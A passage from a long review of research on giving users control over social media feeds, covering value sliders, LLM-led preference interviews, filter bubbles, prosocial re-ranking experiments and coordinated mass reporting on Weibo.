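To check the labels, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used about 4,500 posts that at least four people had each rated. GPT-4o's scores differed from the human average by 0.95 points on average, while a single person's differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model's scores are therefore about as close to the average as a person's, but people don't agree very closely. Most posts are unrelated to any given value, and a one-point error is enough to make such a post count as slightly supporting it. Some of the disagreement is also about what a post means, which a better model wouldn't remove. A user who sees a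 joke about vegetarians as intolerant, when most people see it as harmless, will think the system is making mistakes.

### Whether people recognise the feed they asked for

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers took roughly 270 posts at a time from each person's "For You" feed and made two feeds of 20 posts from them. One kept X's order, and the other put the posts that best expressed one of the person's top values first. The person then saw both feeds without labels and chose the one that seemed to have more content reflecting that value. Participants did this for four values each and chose correctly in 76.1 per cent of trials.

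Guessing alone would have been right 50 per cent of the time. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised the feed in about 52 per cent of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest.

The results varied widely between values. People picked the right feed 89.7 per cent of the time for caring and 89.1 per cent for universal concern, which covers equality and justice. The figure for dominance was 100 per cent, but only four people had it among their values. The lowest figure, 47.1 per cent, was for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting or harming other people. This is discouraging because many ethical flags are about content that upsets or harms people, although with 17 people the true rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 71 per cent. Considerate posts may be hard to notice, since what makes them considerate is often what the author left out.

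In the second experiment, 250 Americans set the weights themselves, using sliders, and watched the feed change. Everyone saw all 19 sliders, but most groups were limited to moving between one and five. They then had to tell their own feed from X's in four trials with new posts. People who had moved one slider were right 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for people who had moved more. On the same assumption about guessing, they recognised their feeds in about 45 and 23 per cent of trials respectively. Once people had moved more than one slider, moving still more didn't clearly make recognition worse.

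X's ranking may be a hard comparison because it already contains some of what people ask for. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues repeated the test with a randomly shuffled feed in place of X's, people with all 19 sliders were right 69.4 per cent of the time, up from 61.0 per cent. Only 37 people had all 19 sliders in the repeat.

Recognition shows that moving a slider changed the posts in the intended direction, by enough for many people to notice. Most users of a "not interested" button can't confirm that much. Recognition doesn't show that the setting was right, because neither experiment measured which feed people would rather read. Someone who turned up achievement and hated the resulting 20 posts from managers boasting about their promotions would still count as a success if they recognized the change.

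A failure to recognise a feed is also ambiguous. Someone who turns five values down slightly may get exactly the feed they wanted and still be unable to pick it out. The drop from 72.6 to 61.5 per cent could mean that the values blur together in the ranking, which would be a reason for a company to offer fewer sliders. It could also mean that people find it hard to keep several values in mind while comparing 40 posts, in which case a note on each post explaining why it is there might be enough.

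### Whether the settings were right

The best available check is to compare people's slider settings with their questionnaire answers. For the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the correlation averaged 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. A correlation of this size means that the questionnaire accounts for around 15 per cent of the variation in the sliders. The correlation was above zero for 93.6 per cent of these people but statistically significant for only 18 of them (38.3 per cent), partly because a correlation based on just 19 pairs of numbers has to reach about 0.46 to be significant. Most people's settings therefore seem loosely related to their values.

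Even that result may overstate how well the sliders capture people's values. Participants had answered 57 questions about their values just before using the sliders, and their task was to create the feed that best matched those values. In everyday use, someone might set the same sliders quite differently.

People can also deliberately set the sliders differently from their stated values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 13 other people to think aloud while they moved the sliders. One cared about nature but turned it down, expecting that on Twitter people would "amplify the worst part of it". A system that set the sliders from the questionnaire would have given this person the posts they were trying to avoid. Others used the sliders to look for particular topics. One raised achievement to get posts about AI, and another raised responsibility and equality to find research on fairness in computer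 science.

A slider setting is therefore not necessarily a moral statement. Someone who turns down tradition may reject traditional morality or may just want to see fewer wedding photographs. People who use a value as a stand-in for a topic may also get unrelated posts. The person looking for AI posts also got posts from a motivational speaker, and happened to like him.

The names of the values also caused some trouble. Schwartz wrote for psychologists, and the researchers consulted a psychologist before changing "face" to "reputation" and "rule conformity" to "lawfulness". Each slider had a definition beside it, but one person in the think-aloud study still couldn't predict how some of the sliders would affect the ranking. A phone app would have less room for definitions, and its users would be less patient.

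X's own feeds leaned heavily towards pleasure and novelty. Values focused on the self were more than twice as strong in them as values focused on society, on a measure that gives more weight to posts near the top. After people set their sliders, self-transcendence values rose by 4.47 points on this measure and self-enhancement values by 1.27. People may really want to see more concern for others than X shows them. But they also made these choices for researchers, straight after a questionnaire about what matters in life, and few people in that position would ask for more posts that value wealth and power.

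The order of the value-ranked feeds had almost no relation to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion is fair for the order of posts, but X had already picked those few hundred posts for each person from a far larger supply, and the experiment couldn't measure how well that selection suited them.

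### Objections that people don't foresee

Sliders at least remind people of the options. Someone who describes a feed in writing has to think of everything, and people tend to list what they want and forget what would spoil it. This seems to be the main reason the language-model interviews that Popowski and colleagues tested worked better than revising alone. Afterwards, participants were glad not to see "flag burning" and "a dog being sick", which they hadn't thought to rule out at first. Under an ordinary system, they would have to see such content before they could flag it.

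After each answer in the interview, the user rates the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. One participant wanted news about "my community" but had not said where that was. Another followed two sports teams and, when asked about tone, said it was essential for posts to be factual, which removed many of the opinions posted by fans.

The interviews improved the feeds moderately. Participants liked 56 per cent of the posts in the feed based on the interview, compared with 50 per cent in the feed based on their first description. Even after a detailed conversation about what they wanted, they disliked 22 per cent of the posts, compared with 28 per cent in the other feed. This was partly because the system had at most 20,000 posts to choose from. One Star Wars fan got less about Star Wars after the interview because the extra conditions had diluted the main request. Others found their new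 feeds "extremely repetitive".

The interview also changed how people judged posts. Interviewed participants rated the posts based on their first descriptions lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues think that spelling out their wishes made people more demanding. This complicates any test based on satisfaction, since a company that asked its users careful questions could improve their feeds and still see ratings fall.

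Participants often copied the model's suggestions into their answers, sometimes word for word. Some preferences were therefore probably formed during the interview, which makes it hard to say that the feed "captured" them. If the model offers "no graphic injuries" as an example and the user agrees, the user may already have had that objection or may have adopted it from the example. Repeating the interview a week later with different examples would help to distinguish the two, but the study took place in a single session. Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it.

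### Asking people while they watch

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension of the same name that asks users questions within YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts" or "video games", and for each entry the extension makes a list of what that entry covers. As the user scrolls, the extension compares the next few videos with these lists. If it can't tell whether a video matches, it asks the user and adjusts the list. If the user dislikes a video, the extension may suggest a new entry.

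Compass removes videos that match an "Avoid" entry before the user reaches them. Getting more of something is harder, because YouTube controls the supply. When fewer than 6 per cent of the videos from the past 48 hours match a "See More" entry, Compass searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's system will recommend others like them. If that doesn't work, Compass inserts videos directly into the feed.

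Fifteen people, nearly all aged 18 to 24, took part in up to five half-hour sessions each over ten days. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a version that also let them write preferences and filtered out what they wanted to avoid, but showed no questions in the feed. This version tried to steer YouTube once after each new "See More" entry, and again only if the participant pressed a button on a separate page.

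| Average per person | Compass | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Background attempts to steer YouTube | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Share of videos matching "See More" | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Share of videos matching "Avoid" | 6.5% | 19.0% (difference not significant) |

The prompts explain the result in the first row. Compass users made 92 changes to their preferences, 73 of them without leaving the feed, while the comparison group made one in total. One person in that group forgot the system existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". Mozilla similarly found that people on YouTube gave more feedback when the button was right in front of them.

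Barua and colleagues attribute the better feeds mostly to the background steering rather than to the prompts, and the timing supports them. Compass feeds matched people's wishes well from the start and stayed at about the same level, so the later refinements can't have added much. The comparison feeds began far behind and gained about 6 percentage points per session. They hadn't caught up by the end, but a study lasting months might find a much smaller difference. To measure what the prompts contribute, the researchers would need a third version that asks questions but leaves the steering to the user.

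A classifier, rather than the users, decided which videos matched. When the researchers compared this kind of classifier with users' own judgements, it scored 0.675 on a measure that combines how many matches it finds with how many of its picks are right, where 1 would be perfect. It therefore made many mistakes, although there is no obvious reason why they should favour Compass. Watch time offers a rough check, and it suggests that people did want what they had asked for. The matching videos made up 49 per cent of what Compass users saw and 59 per cent of their viewing time, so people watched them, on average, about one and a half times as long as the others.

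The results for objections are much weaker. Both versions filtered out videos that people wanted to avoid, and the gap between 6.5 and 19.0 per cent could be due to chance in a group of 15. The objections were also fairly general. People mostly wanted to avoid AI-generated, low-quality or violent videos, and they wrote mainly about topics and seldom about things like compulsive viewing. Barua and colleagues suggest that prompts inside a feed keep people focused on what is on the screen. Some participants wanted to specify a video's style or intent, which Compass may miss because it works from a short description based on a few still images and details such as the title. A teacher asking it to avoid videos that glamorise starvation might have the same difficulty as with Meta's Shape Your Feed.

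The researchers recruited participants through personal connections and word of mouth, and paid them 80 dollars each. People who know a system's inventor may judge it more kindly than strangers would, although this would affect the interviews more than the counts of what people did. Novelty could also have affected behavior over the ten days. Compass users became less likely to reject its prompts as the study went on, which may mean that the prompts improved or that people stopped bothering to correct them.

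### The wish to look good

People may also describe a better feed than the one they would actually read. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied this in 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half of the posts came from sources the researchers classed as low quality, such as conspiracy pages and highly partisan ones. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed.

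Kim and colleagues counted a gap when someone had engaged with a low-quality post but had given that kind of post no more than one coin. They wanted to know how people explain such a gap, so they interviewed only people who had one, and their study can't show how common it is. The recruitment figures imply that 34 of the 38 people who took the test had a gap. But an even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so giving one coin is hardly a rejection, and a test this loose will catch many people whose words and actions don't conflict.

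The comparison within the group has the same problem. The 20 participants gave more coins to high-quality posts without engaging with them more, but the researchers had selected people who behaved in roughly that way.

Wording probably matters too. Asking about an "ideal" feed encourages people to describe one they would be proud of, while asking what they would like to read on the bus home might have led them to give gossip a few more coins. Neither question is the correct one, and Kim and colleagues accept that people's true preferences may be impossible to establish. They still consider the coins a better guide than the clicks because people had time to think. This reasoning is close to the two-selves theory and has the same weakness, which is that people also have time to think about how they will look.

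To reduce this pressure, the interviewers asked participants to design a feed for somebody else. Each participant chose one of three fictional people, such as an 18-year-old with no firm political views, then selected and ranked posts for that person from a set of 15. They talked most about balance between viewpoints and about accuracy, which 11 of them mentioned. Seven mentioned relevance and five mentioned entertainment. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total likes, comments and shares less than random orders did, so they were ranking many of the popular posts low.

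Choosing for a fictional person spares people from admitting that they enjoy gossip, but it also changes the question, because people may choose things for others that they wouldn't choose for themselves. One participant left out darker material because the fictional reader didn't "need to deal with something like this". Like a public objection, that is a judgement made on someone else's behalf, so the study is probably better evidence of what young people think others should see than of what they want for themselves.

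Participants were mostly happier with their own feeds than with the popularity ranking, but the interviewers had labelled that ranking "Engagement-max Feed". Preferring it would have been awkward after an hour of discussing the values a good feed should have. The slider experiments made a fairer comparison because their feeds were unlabelled, but participants did not have to say which feed they preferred.

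The difficulties participants ran into are more convincing, since they had no reason to invent them. Two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, and ended up with attention-grabbing posts much like those in the popularity ranking. People can sincerely value accuracy without being able to recognise it, so a system that asks them to flag inaccurate posts will get poor information from some of its most conscientious users. Another participant couldn't decide about a post that was factually correct but likely to stir up hostility between the parties. Separate sliders for accuracy and civility would record that both matter to this person, but wouldn't determine what to do with the post.

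One participant expected people's wishes to change with their mood, because they might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others. These studies provide little evidence about such changes, since even the longest, the test of Compass, lasted only ten days.

### Why people flag, and why they hold back

People in an experiment use a control because a researcher has asked them to, but in ordinary life they have to decide whether objecting is worth the trouble. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese apps about how they tried to influence what the apps recommended. The apps were mainly Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote. Most of the users were between 18 and 25.

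| What people did on purpose to change their feed | Number who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Tapped "Not interested" | 21 |
| Skipped or ignored a post | 20 |
| Searched for something new | 19 |
| Opened a post to get more like it | 14 |
| Stopped using the app or switched to another | 12 |
| Lingered on a post | 4 |
| Reported a post or user | 3 |
| Blocked a user | 2 |

People's reasons for objecting affected which method they used. Those who wanted to get rid of offensive content, advertisements or other inappropriate material mostly used the official buttons (10 of 12 mentions), but they reported or blocked only when they felt strongly. Those who were bored with a repetitive feed mostly used indirect methods (24 of 29 mentions), especially searching. Serious objections may therefore make up a larger share of flags than of users' dislikes overall.

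People use the "Not interested" button differently. One woman kept it for recommendations she "deeply detested" and swiped past the rest, so her flags are strong evidence of an objection. Another participant tapped it to make room for more unusual posts, which is a request for variety. A system could learn some of this difference from how often each person flags, without asking for a reason.

Many participants doubted that the button did much. One noticed that it stopped closely related posts but let through others that were only somewhat related, so she used it less. She also suspected that the app reduced a topic gradually to test whether she would keep objecting. She may be wrong about the motive, but the pattern resembles the results of the YouTube audits, where a single tap had little effect but 40 had a large one. The people who most need to persist are then the most likely to give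 up, because they get no sign that the first few taps have had any effect.

Li and colleagues call these substitutes "intentional implicit feedback", meaning ordinary behaviour that people use as a deliberate signal. One man spent longer on snowboarding videos than on badminton, which he already liked, to signal his new interest to the app. Others watched videos to the end, or several times, to show that they wanted more. One participant talked loudly about a topic near the phone, hoping the app was listening.

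These methods feel easier than pressing a button, but an app can't easily tell them from ordinary skipping and watching. A search can also bring unwanted results. One woman looked up exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Li and colleagues want platforms to recognise when such behaviour is deliberate, and to show people how it changes their recommendations. The second suggestion seems more promising, because guessing intentions from a swipe is very hard, while an app could easily display "showing you less of this" after a skip and let the user correct it.

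Some of the 12 people who stopped using an app or switched to another left for a while to let the recommendations "cool down", as one put it. The company can't tell such a break from a holiday or a busy week at work, so it may never connect the lost visits with the feed that caused them.

A few participants had personal objections to posts but chose not to flag them for the sake of other people. One woman believed that if many users marked a post "Not interested", it might not reach those who needed it, so she swiped past instead. Her worry is reasonable, since flags can train the models that predict what other users will dislike. Another participant thought that some posts showed "facets of the real world" and shouldn't be marked even if they were dull.

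The people in *Cleaning Up the Streets* who flag to keep shared spaces clean have the opposite aim, and would be disappointed to learn that a tap had changed only their own feed. Interviews with volunteers can't show how many users belong to either group. The experiments with sliders, feed interviews and coins can't either, because they relied on Americans who take paid studies online and gave them no chance to affect anyone else's feed. But a platform could serve both groups better without knowing the numbers, by offering one button that affects other people and one that doesn't, and labeling each clearly.

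## Whether user control narrows the feed

A button that changes only the user's own feed can still affect other people. If users can remove whatever offends them, they may also remove opposing views, and citizens who never see each other's arguments may find it harder to settle disagreements. The result is usually called a filter bubble, a feed that personalisation has narrowed until it mostly repeats the user's existing interests or views. YouTube appealed to this worry when it told Mozilla that its controls don't remove whole viewpoints. In one experiment, the range of views shrank about as much for readers who couldn't set the politics of their news as for readers who could.

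### Topics, views and extremity

People who complain that a feed has narrowed may mean that it covers fewer topics or carries fewer political views. They often also mean that it has become more extreme, which is a separate matter.

Take a feed of ten political posts, each rated from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). Its extremity is the posts' average distance from zero. Its spread of views depends on p, the share of posts with each rating:

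spread = −(sum of p × log p over the five ratings) / log 5

The spread is 1 if all five ratings are equally common and 0 if every post has the same rating. Here are four versions of the feed:

| Feed | Topics | Ratings of the ten posts | Extremity | Spread of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | Two at each rating | 1.2 | 1 |
| Partisan posts hidden | 5 | Ten at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right-wing posts hidden | 5 | Ten at −1 | 1 | 0 |
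| Mild posts hidden | 2 | Five at −2, five at +2 | 2 | 0.43 |

Someone who hides all partisan posts sees more topics and nothing extreme, but only centrist views. Hiding just right-wing posts makes the feed slightly less extreme than the original but removes all disagreement between the parties. A company could truthfully describe this second feed as calmer and more varied in its subjects.

Ratings of this kind also don't measure tone. A polite argument for abolishing border controls might score −2, while a vicious personal attack by a centrist scores 0. A person who objects to cruelty would want to hide only the attack.

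*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* also distinguishes diversity, the variety within one list, from novelty, how far recommendations depart from what the person has seen before. Xu and colleagues found a small rise in new interests, which concerns novelty. Barua and colleagues found no significant difference in the diversity of content between Compass and its comparison version. Neither result shows what happened to the range of political views.

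### Readers with sliders

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, measured both extremity and spread. They ran the study between September and December 2021, using articles from 2019 and 2020, and first published it at a conference in 2024. The study therefore predates the controls that let people write requests in plain words.

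The participants were 102 American voters from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They first gave their positions on 11 topics, such as abortion, guns and taxes, and said how much each interested them. The system used these answers to choose the first articles, then showed articles one at a time until the participant had voted 30 up or down, which took about an hour.

Half the participants could only vote. The other half also had two sliders for each topic, one for how much of it they saw and one for its political slant. The sliders started at the positions the system had inferred, so people could see its picture of them and correct it. The system opened the sliders after every five articles, and after three down-votes in a row. It ranked articles by this formula:

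score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × match with the user's profile

The match gives equal weight to topic and political slant. People who moved a slider changed the part of the formula with the larger weight, which gave them far more control than a "show less" button does.

The researchers compared the 200 top-ranked articles at the beginning and end of the session. For each measure, they divided participants into thirds by their feeds' starting values.

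| Starting level on that measure | Extremity, with sliders | Extremity, votes only | Spread of views, with sliders | Spread of views, votes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.15 | −0.12 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Medium | −0.43 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| High | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.37 | −0.24 |
| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.16 |

People whose feeds began with medium or high extremity used the sliders to reduce it, while voting alone changed little. People who began with the mildest feeds moved towards more extreme content. That increase could be chance on its own, but it differs significantly from the decrease among people who could only vote. The researchers suggest that readers may be looking for a "sweet spot" of extremity.

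People may simply have used the sliders carelessly, which would produce much the same pattern, because a feed at the end of the scale can only move inwards and one at the centre can only move outwards. The first feeds may also have been more partisan than people wanted. The system gave the most liberal articles to anyone who took the most liberal position on a topic, but someone can firmly believe that abortion should be legal without wanting the most partisan coverage of it.

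One result is evidence against carelessness. Among people who initially liked a middling share of their articles, that share rose for those with sliders and fell for those without, a difference of 14 percentage points. But among people with sliders who initially liked most of their articles, the share fell by 9 points.

The spread of views fell by about the same amount for people with and without sliders. For scale, a feed that goes from four equally common ratings to three loses 0.18. People without sliders barely moved towards the centre, so ordinary votes were enough to narrow a feed. The statement in the paper's abstract that the move to the centre "came at the expense of" political diversity could therefore mislead readers into blaming the sliders.

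The sliders may have protected people who started with a moderate spread and increased the loss for those who started with a wide one. The evidence is weak because each cell of the table has only about 17 people, and none of the comparisons between the two halves of the study passes the stricter threshold the researchers used to allow for multiple tests.

The spread can also hide narrowing within a topic. A reader who asks for liberal articles on abortion and conservative ones on taxes gets a feed that is varied by this measure, but doesn't see the other side of either issue.

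Readers found the narrowing hard to notice. Both the people with sliders and those without tended to agree that they had seen diverse political views. After those without sliders saw a chart of the political ratings of the articles they had been shown, far fewer of them still agreed. People with sliders felt they had learned more about how recommendations work but enjoyed the system less.

### Feeds based on what people say they want

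*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 Twitter users. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest from accounts that person followed. They asked each person whether they wanted to see tweets like these, then worked out what a feed ranked by the answers would have contained.

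Ranking tweets by whether people said they wanted them reduced anger, partisanship and hostility towards the other party. It may also have increased the share of tweets that people agreed with. If so, the resulting feed would resemble the version of the ten-post table with right-wing posts hidden, which is milder than the original and more one-sided. A variant that used a different rule to break ties between equally wanted tweets avoided the increase, so the narrowing may depend on ranking details that users never see.

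People may also apply a fair principle unevenly. Someone who sincerely objects to insults will probably notice more of the ones aimed at their own side. If they flag only those, the insults left in their feed will be aimed at everyone else.

Some people want variety. In a test of film recommendations based on plain-language requests in *CTRL-Rec* (2025), one participant deleted the detail from her request because "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a recommender that let people switch to a more diverse ranking. Over 53 days, people clicked on 65.4 per cent of the standard recommendations and about 62 per cent of the diverse ones. The paper concludes that diversity works better as an option than when imposed, though the difference in clicks is small.

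### Filter bubbles without such controls

Whether user control makes things worse depends on how narrow feeds already are, and researchers disagree about that. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 129 studies and counted 76 that supported the idea that social media sort people into like-minded groups, 27 with mixed results and 26 with little or no support.

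Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. Studies of who follows or reposts whom tend to find separate camps, while studies of everything a person reads and watches, including newspapers and television, tend to find more variety. Both findings can be right, since someone may repost only their own side and still hear the other side on the evening news.

The review also links Reddit's customisable ranking to more diverse exposure than Facebook's. This is mildly encouraging for user control, but Reddit differs from Facebook in many other ways. For example, people join its forums by subject, so a gardening forum can bring together people with different politics.

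A feed can become more extreme without users asking for it. In the experiments and simulations in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), giving more weight to engagement and personalisation increased the popularity of articles read by people with extreme views. The ranking then showed those articles to people with more moderate views, who read more of them. Giving deliberate objections more weight than engagement could therefore make a feed less extreme, even if it also made the feed more one-sided.

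The effects of a narrowed feed may also last after the ranking changes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment that randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved people's political opinions to the right, but switching away from it did not move them back. This seems to be partly because people on the algorithmic feed had started following conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. Likewise, if a user turns off a filter after a year, the accounts they followed while it was on might keep their feed narrow.

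### Lowering hostile posts for everyone

In the studies of sliders and stated wishes, each person gets a feed based on their own choices. Someone with a public objection to a post wants it ranked lower for other people too, including those who haven't objected to it. Two field experiments during the 2024 American election campaign tested something close to this by using browser extensions to reorder people's real feeds.

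In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 users of X for ten days. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for the first three days. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

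In one experiment, half of the 727 participants had these posts pushed far down their feeds and saw 91 per cent fewer of them. In the other, half of the 529 participants saw about 23 per cent more of them, and the added posts matched their own politics. The remaining participants in both experiments kept their usual feeds.

Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.15 to 4.06 and 0.17 to 4.79, almost reach zero. But feelings moved in the expected direction in both experiments, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for either result alone.

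People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100. The survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on emotions. Neither change significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience.

The sample included only Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the warmer feelings lasted.

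A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five new rankings of Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants included a comparison group with ordinary feeds. The organisers chose two of the rankings themselves and took the other three from a competition judged by experts.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on dislike between parties, in standard deviations |
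|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
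| Add News | Added relevant news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The combined effect is tiny. It includes a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. This figure is not quite comparable with Piccardi's 2.11 degrees, which measures only feelings about the other party.

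Three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. The result for polarisation would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but the estimates for all five rankings point in the same direction, and a similar finding by Piccardi and colleagues also supports it.

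Ranking toxic posts lower may have been important, since ranking constructive posts higher had no significant effect on its own. But the results of the two rankings did not differ significantly from each other, so this is only weak evidence.

The changes had little effect on how long people used the platforms. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences overall, on an index that covers things like meaningful connections and content that is "bad for the world". The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which put unfamiliar material in people's feeds. The ranking that lowered toxic posts did not significantly worsen people's experience.

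Only 40 per cent of the sample completed the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the rankings. They also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The experiment, like the companies' own tests on samples of users, couldn't measure how authors would respond. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect that response to increase the benefit, which is plausible but untested.

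### What these experiments say about user control

Participants in these two experiments agreed to take part but had no say in which posts moved. The researchers defined what counted as objectionable and applied the same rule to people who hated political insults and people who enjoyed them. The results are therefore evidence about acting on a public objection that experts have approved, but they can't show what people would choose to remove.

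An optional control would also reach fewer people. If one user in ten switched on a filter for hostile posts and became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, the average change across all users would be about 0.2 degrees. The real figure might well be lower, because people who choose such a filter probably already see and share fewer hostile posts.

In the experiments, removing offensive political posts made people feel slightly warmer toward the other side. This counters one worry about narrowing, that such filtering hardens people against their opponents. A person who asks for fewer insults is therefore probably not harming democracy, provided that the filter applies to insults from both sides.

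### How much narrowing a user is entitled to

A defender of user control can reply that nobody has a duty to read everything. People have always chosen their newspapers, and a person recovering from an eating disorder has no duty to watch diet videos. This argument is convincing when users filter out a topic. If a million people stop seeing diet videos, many of them benefit considerably, and they miss little that they need to know as citizens.

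The reply is weaker for political views, because other people have to live with the results of an election. It would still be odd to force arguments on adults who can leave the app, and the worse experiences with Add News suggest that people notice when someone else tries to improve their feed. But the reply covers only narrowing that a person has chosen. The readers who thought their news was diverse until they saw a chart had not knowingly chosen narrow news. Neither has a user who flags several cruel posts about immigration and then stops seeing one party's posts on the subject because the system mistook an objection to tone for an objection to viewpoint.

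Showing people what a filter removes would help them make an informed choice about using it. Compass already displays brief notices when it hides or inserts a video. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a regular summary of what a person has viewed, including subjects that were prominent for other people but missing from that person's feed. Users could set a goal, such as more political variety, and the system would adjust the feed when it fell short. The paper also proposes an editable log of instructions, with a way to strengthen or weaken each one. These proposals are untested, and a summary of removed posts would need care, since a recovering gambler shouldn't be reminded every week of the betting videos the filter removed.

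User controls could also expire. Cheng and colleagues suggest a daily vote on shared priorities, such as more local news, that would adjust everyone's feed for 24 hours. A platform could also let an individual user's filters on political views lapse after a few months unless the user renews them, and keep other filters until the user removes them. The experiment on X suggests that letting a filter lapse would only partly restore the old feed, because people may have changed whom they follow in the meantime.

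A stricter rule would let people filter by topic or tone but not by viewpoint. They could hide all politics, or all insults, but not all conservatives. But somebody would have to decide what counts as filtering by viewpoint. One of the eight features that Piccardi and colleagues looked for is the biased evaluation of politicised facts, and people in different parties will disagree about which posts are biased. Users could also easily avoid the rule by blocking, one at a time, the accounts they disagree with.

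A platform could keep viewpoint filters but offer a more varied feed beside them, as the recommender in *Beyond Centralization* does. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* notes that most attempts to fix filter bubbles adjust the ranking without letting users decide how much variety they want. A variety slider would let them choose, and the platform could set it fairly high by default so that people who never adjust it still see opposing views.

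## Abuse of flags, and defences against it

The more a flag affects what other people see, the more useful it is to someone who wants to silence an opponent. In mass reporting, people coordinate to flag a post or an account so that the platform suppresses it, whether or not it breaks a rule. Other users misrepresent their views only to train their own feed, for example by exaggerating their objection to a topic. Groups can also coordinate to change a ranking without false complaints, as fans do when they all add the same song to their playlists.

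### Reporting to silence someone

The best-documented mass reporting took place on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Fans of singers and actors run "anti-smear" accounts, which organise reports against people who criticise their idol. Zhao and Chen (2023), in *Let's report our rivals*, collected the posts of 230 such accounts up to July 2021 and interviewed seven fans. Fans send posts they dislike to an anti-smear account, which publishes a list of links and tells its followers which reason to select when reporting them. The followers report each link and leave a comment to confirm it. On average, a call for reports had about eight links and 350 comments.

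The instructions favoured the vaguest reasons on Weibo's menu, "harmful information" and "unclassified", over specific ones such as spam or pornography. A reviewer can check whether a post is spam, but almost anything might count as harmful information. Removing the vague options would make false reports easier to reject, though it would leave some honest users with no category for their objection.

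Many of the fans hardly cared what they were reporting. Administrators removed inactive members from chat rooms, and active members got priority for signing events and early concert tickets. All seven fans said that after reporting posts for a long time, they paid little attention to the content. One usually did "not even look" at it, so a flag from that fan is not evidence that anything is wrong with the post.

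Judging by the comments, the 230 accounts generated more than 70 million reports in their busiest month, around January 2021. Zhao and Chen estimate that at most 30 million posts and 15 million accounts became inaccessible in a single month. These can't all be different posts and accounts, because at the average number of links and comments per call, 70 million reports would cover at most about 1.6 million links. The estimates are probably counts of reports whose targets later disappeared.

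The campaigns' effect is less clear. Targets that disappeared had received more reports on average than those that survived, but the difference was small, and the success rate fell as the campaigns grew. The researchers counted any target they could no longer open in July 2021 as a success, including posts that users had deleted or hidden themselves. Truly offensive posts may also attract more reports and be more likely to disappear. The Chinese government began a campaign against fan groups in 2021, and many of the anti-smear accounts went quiet.

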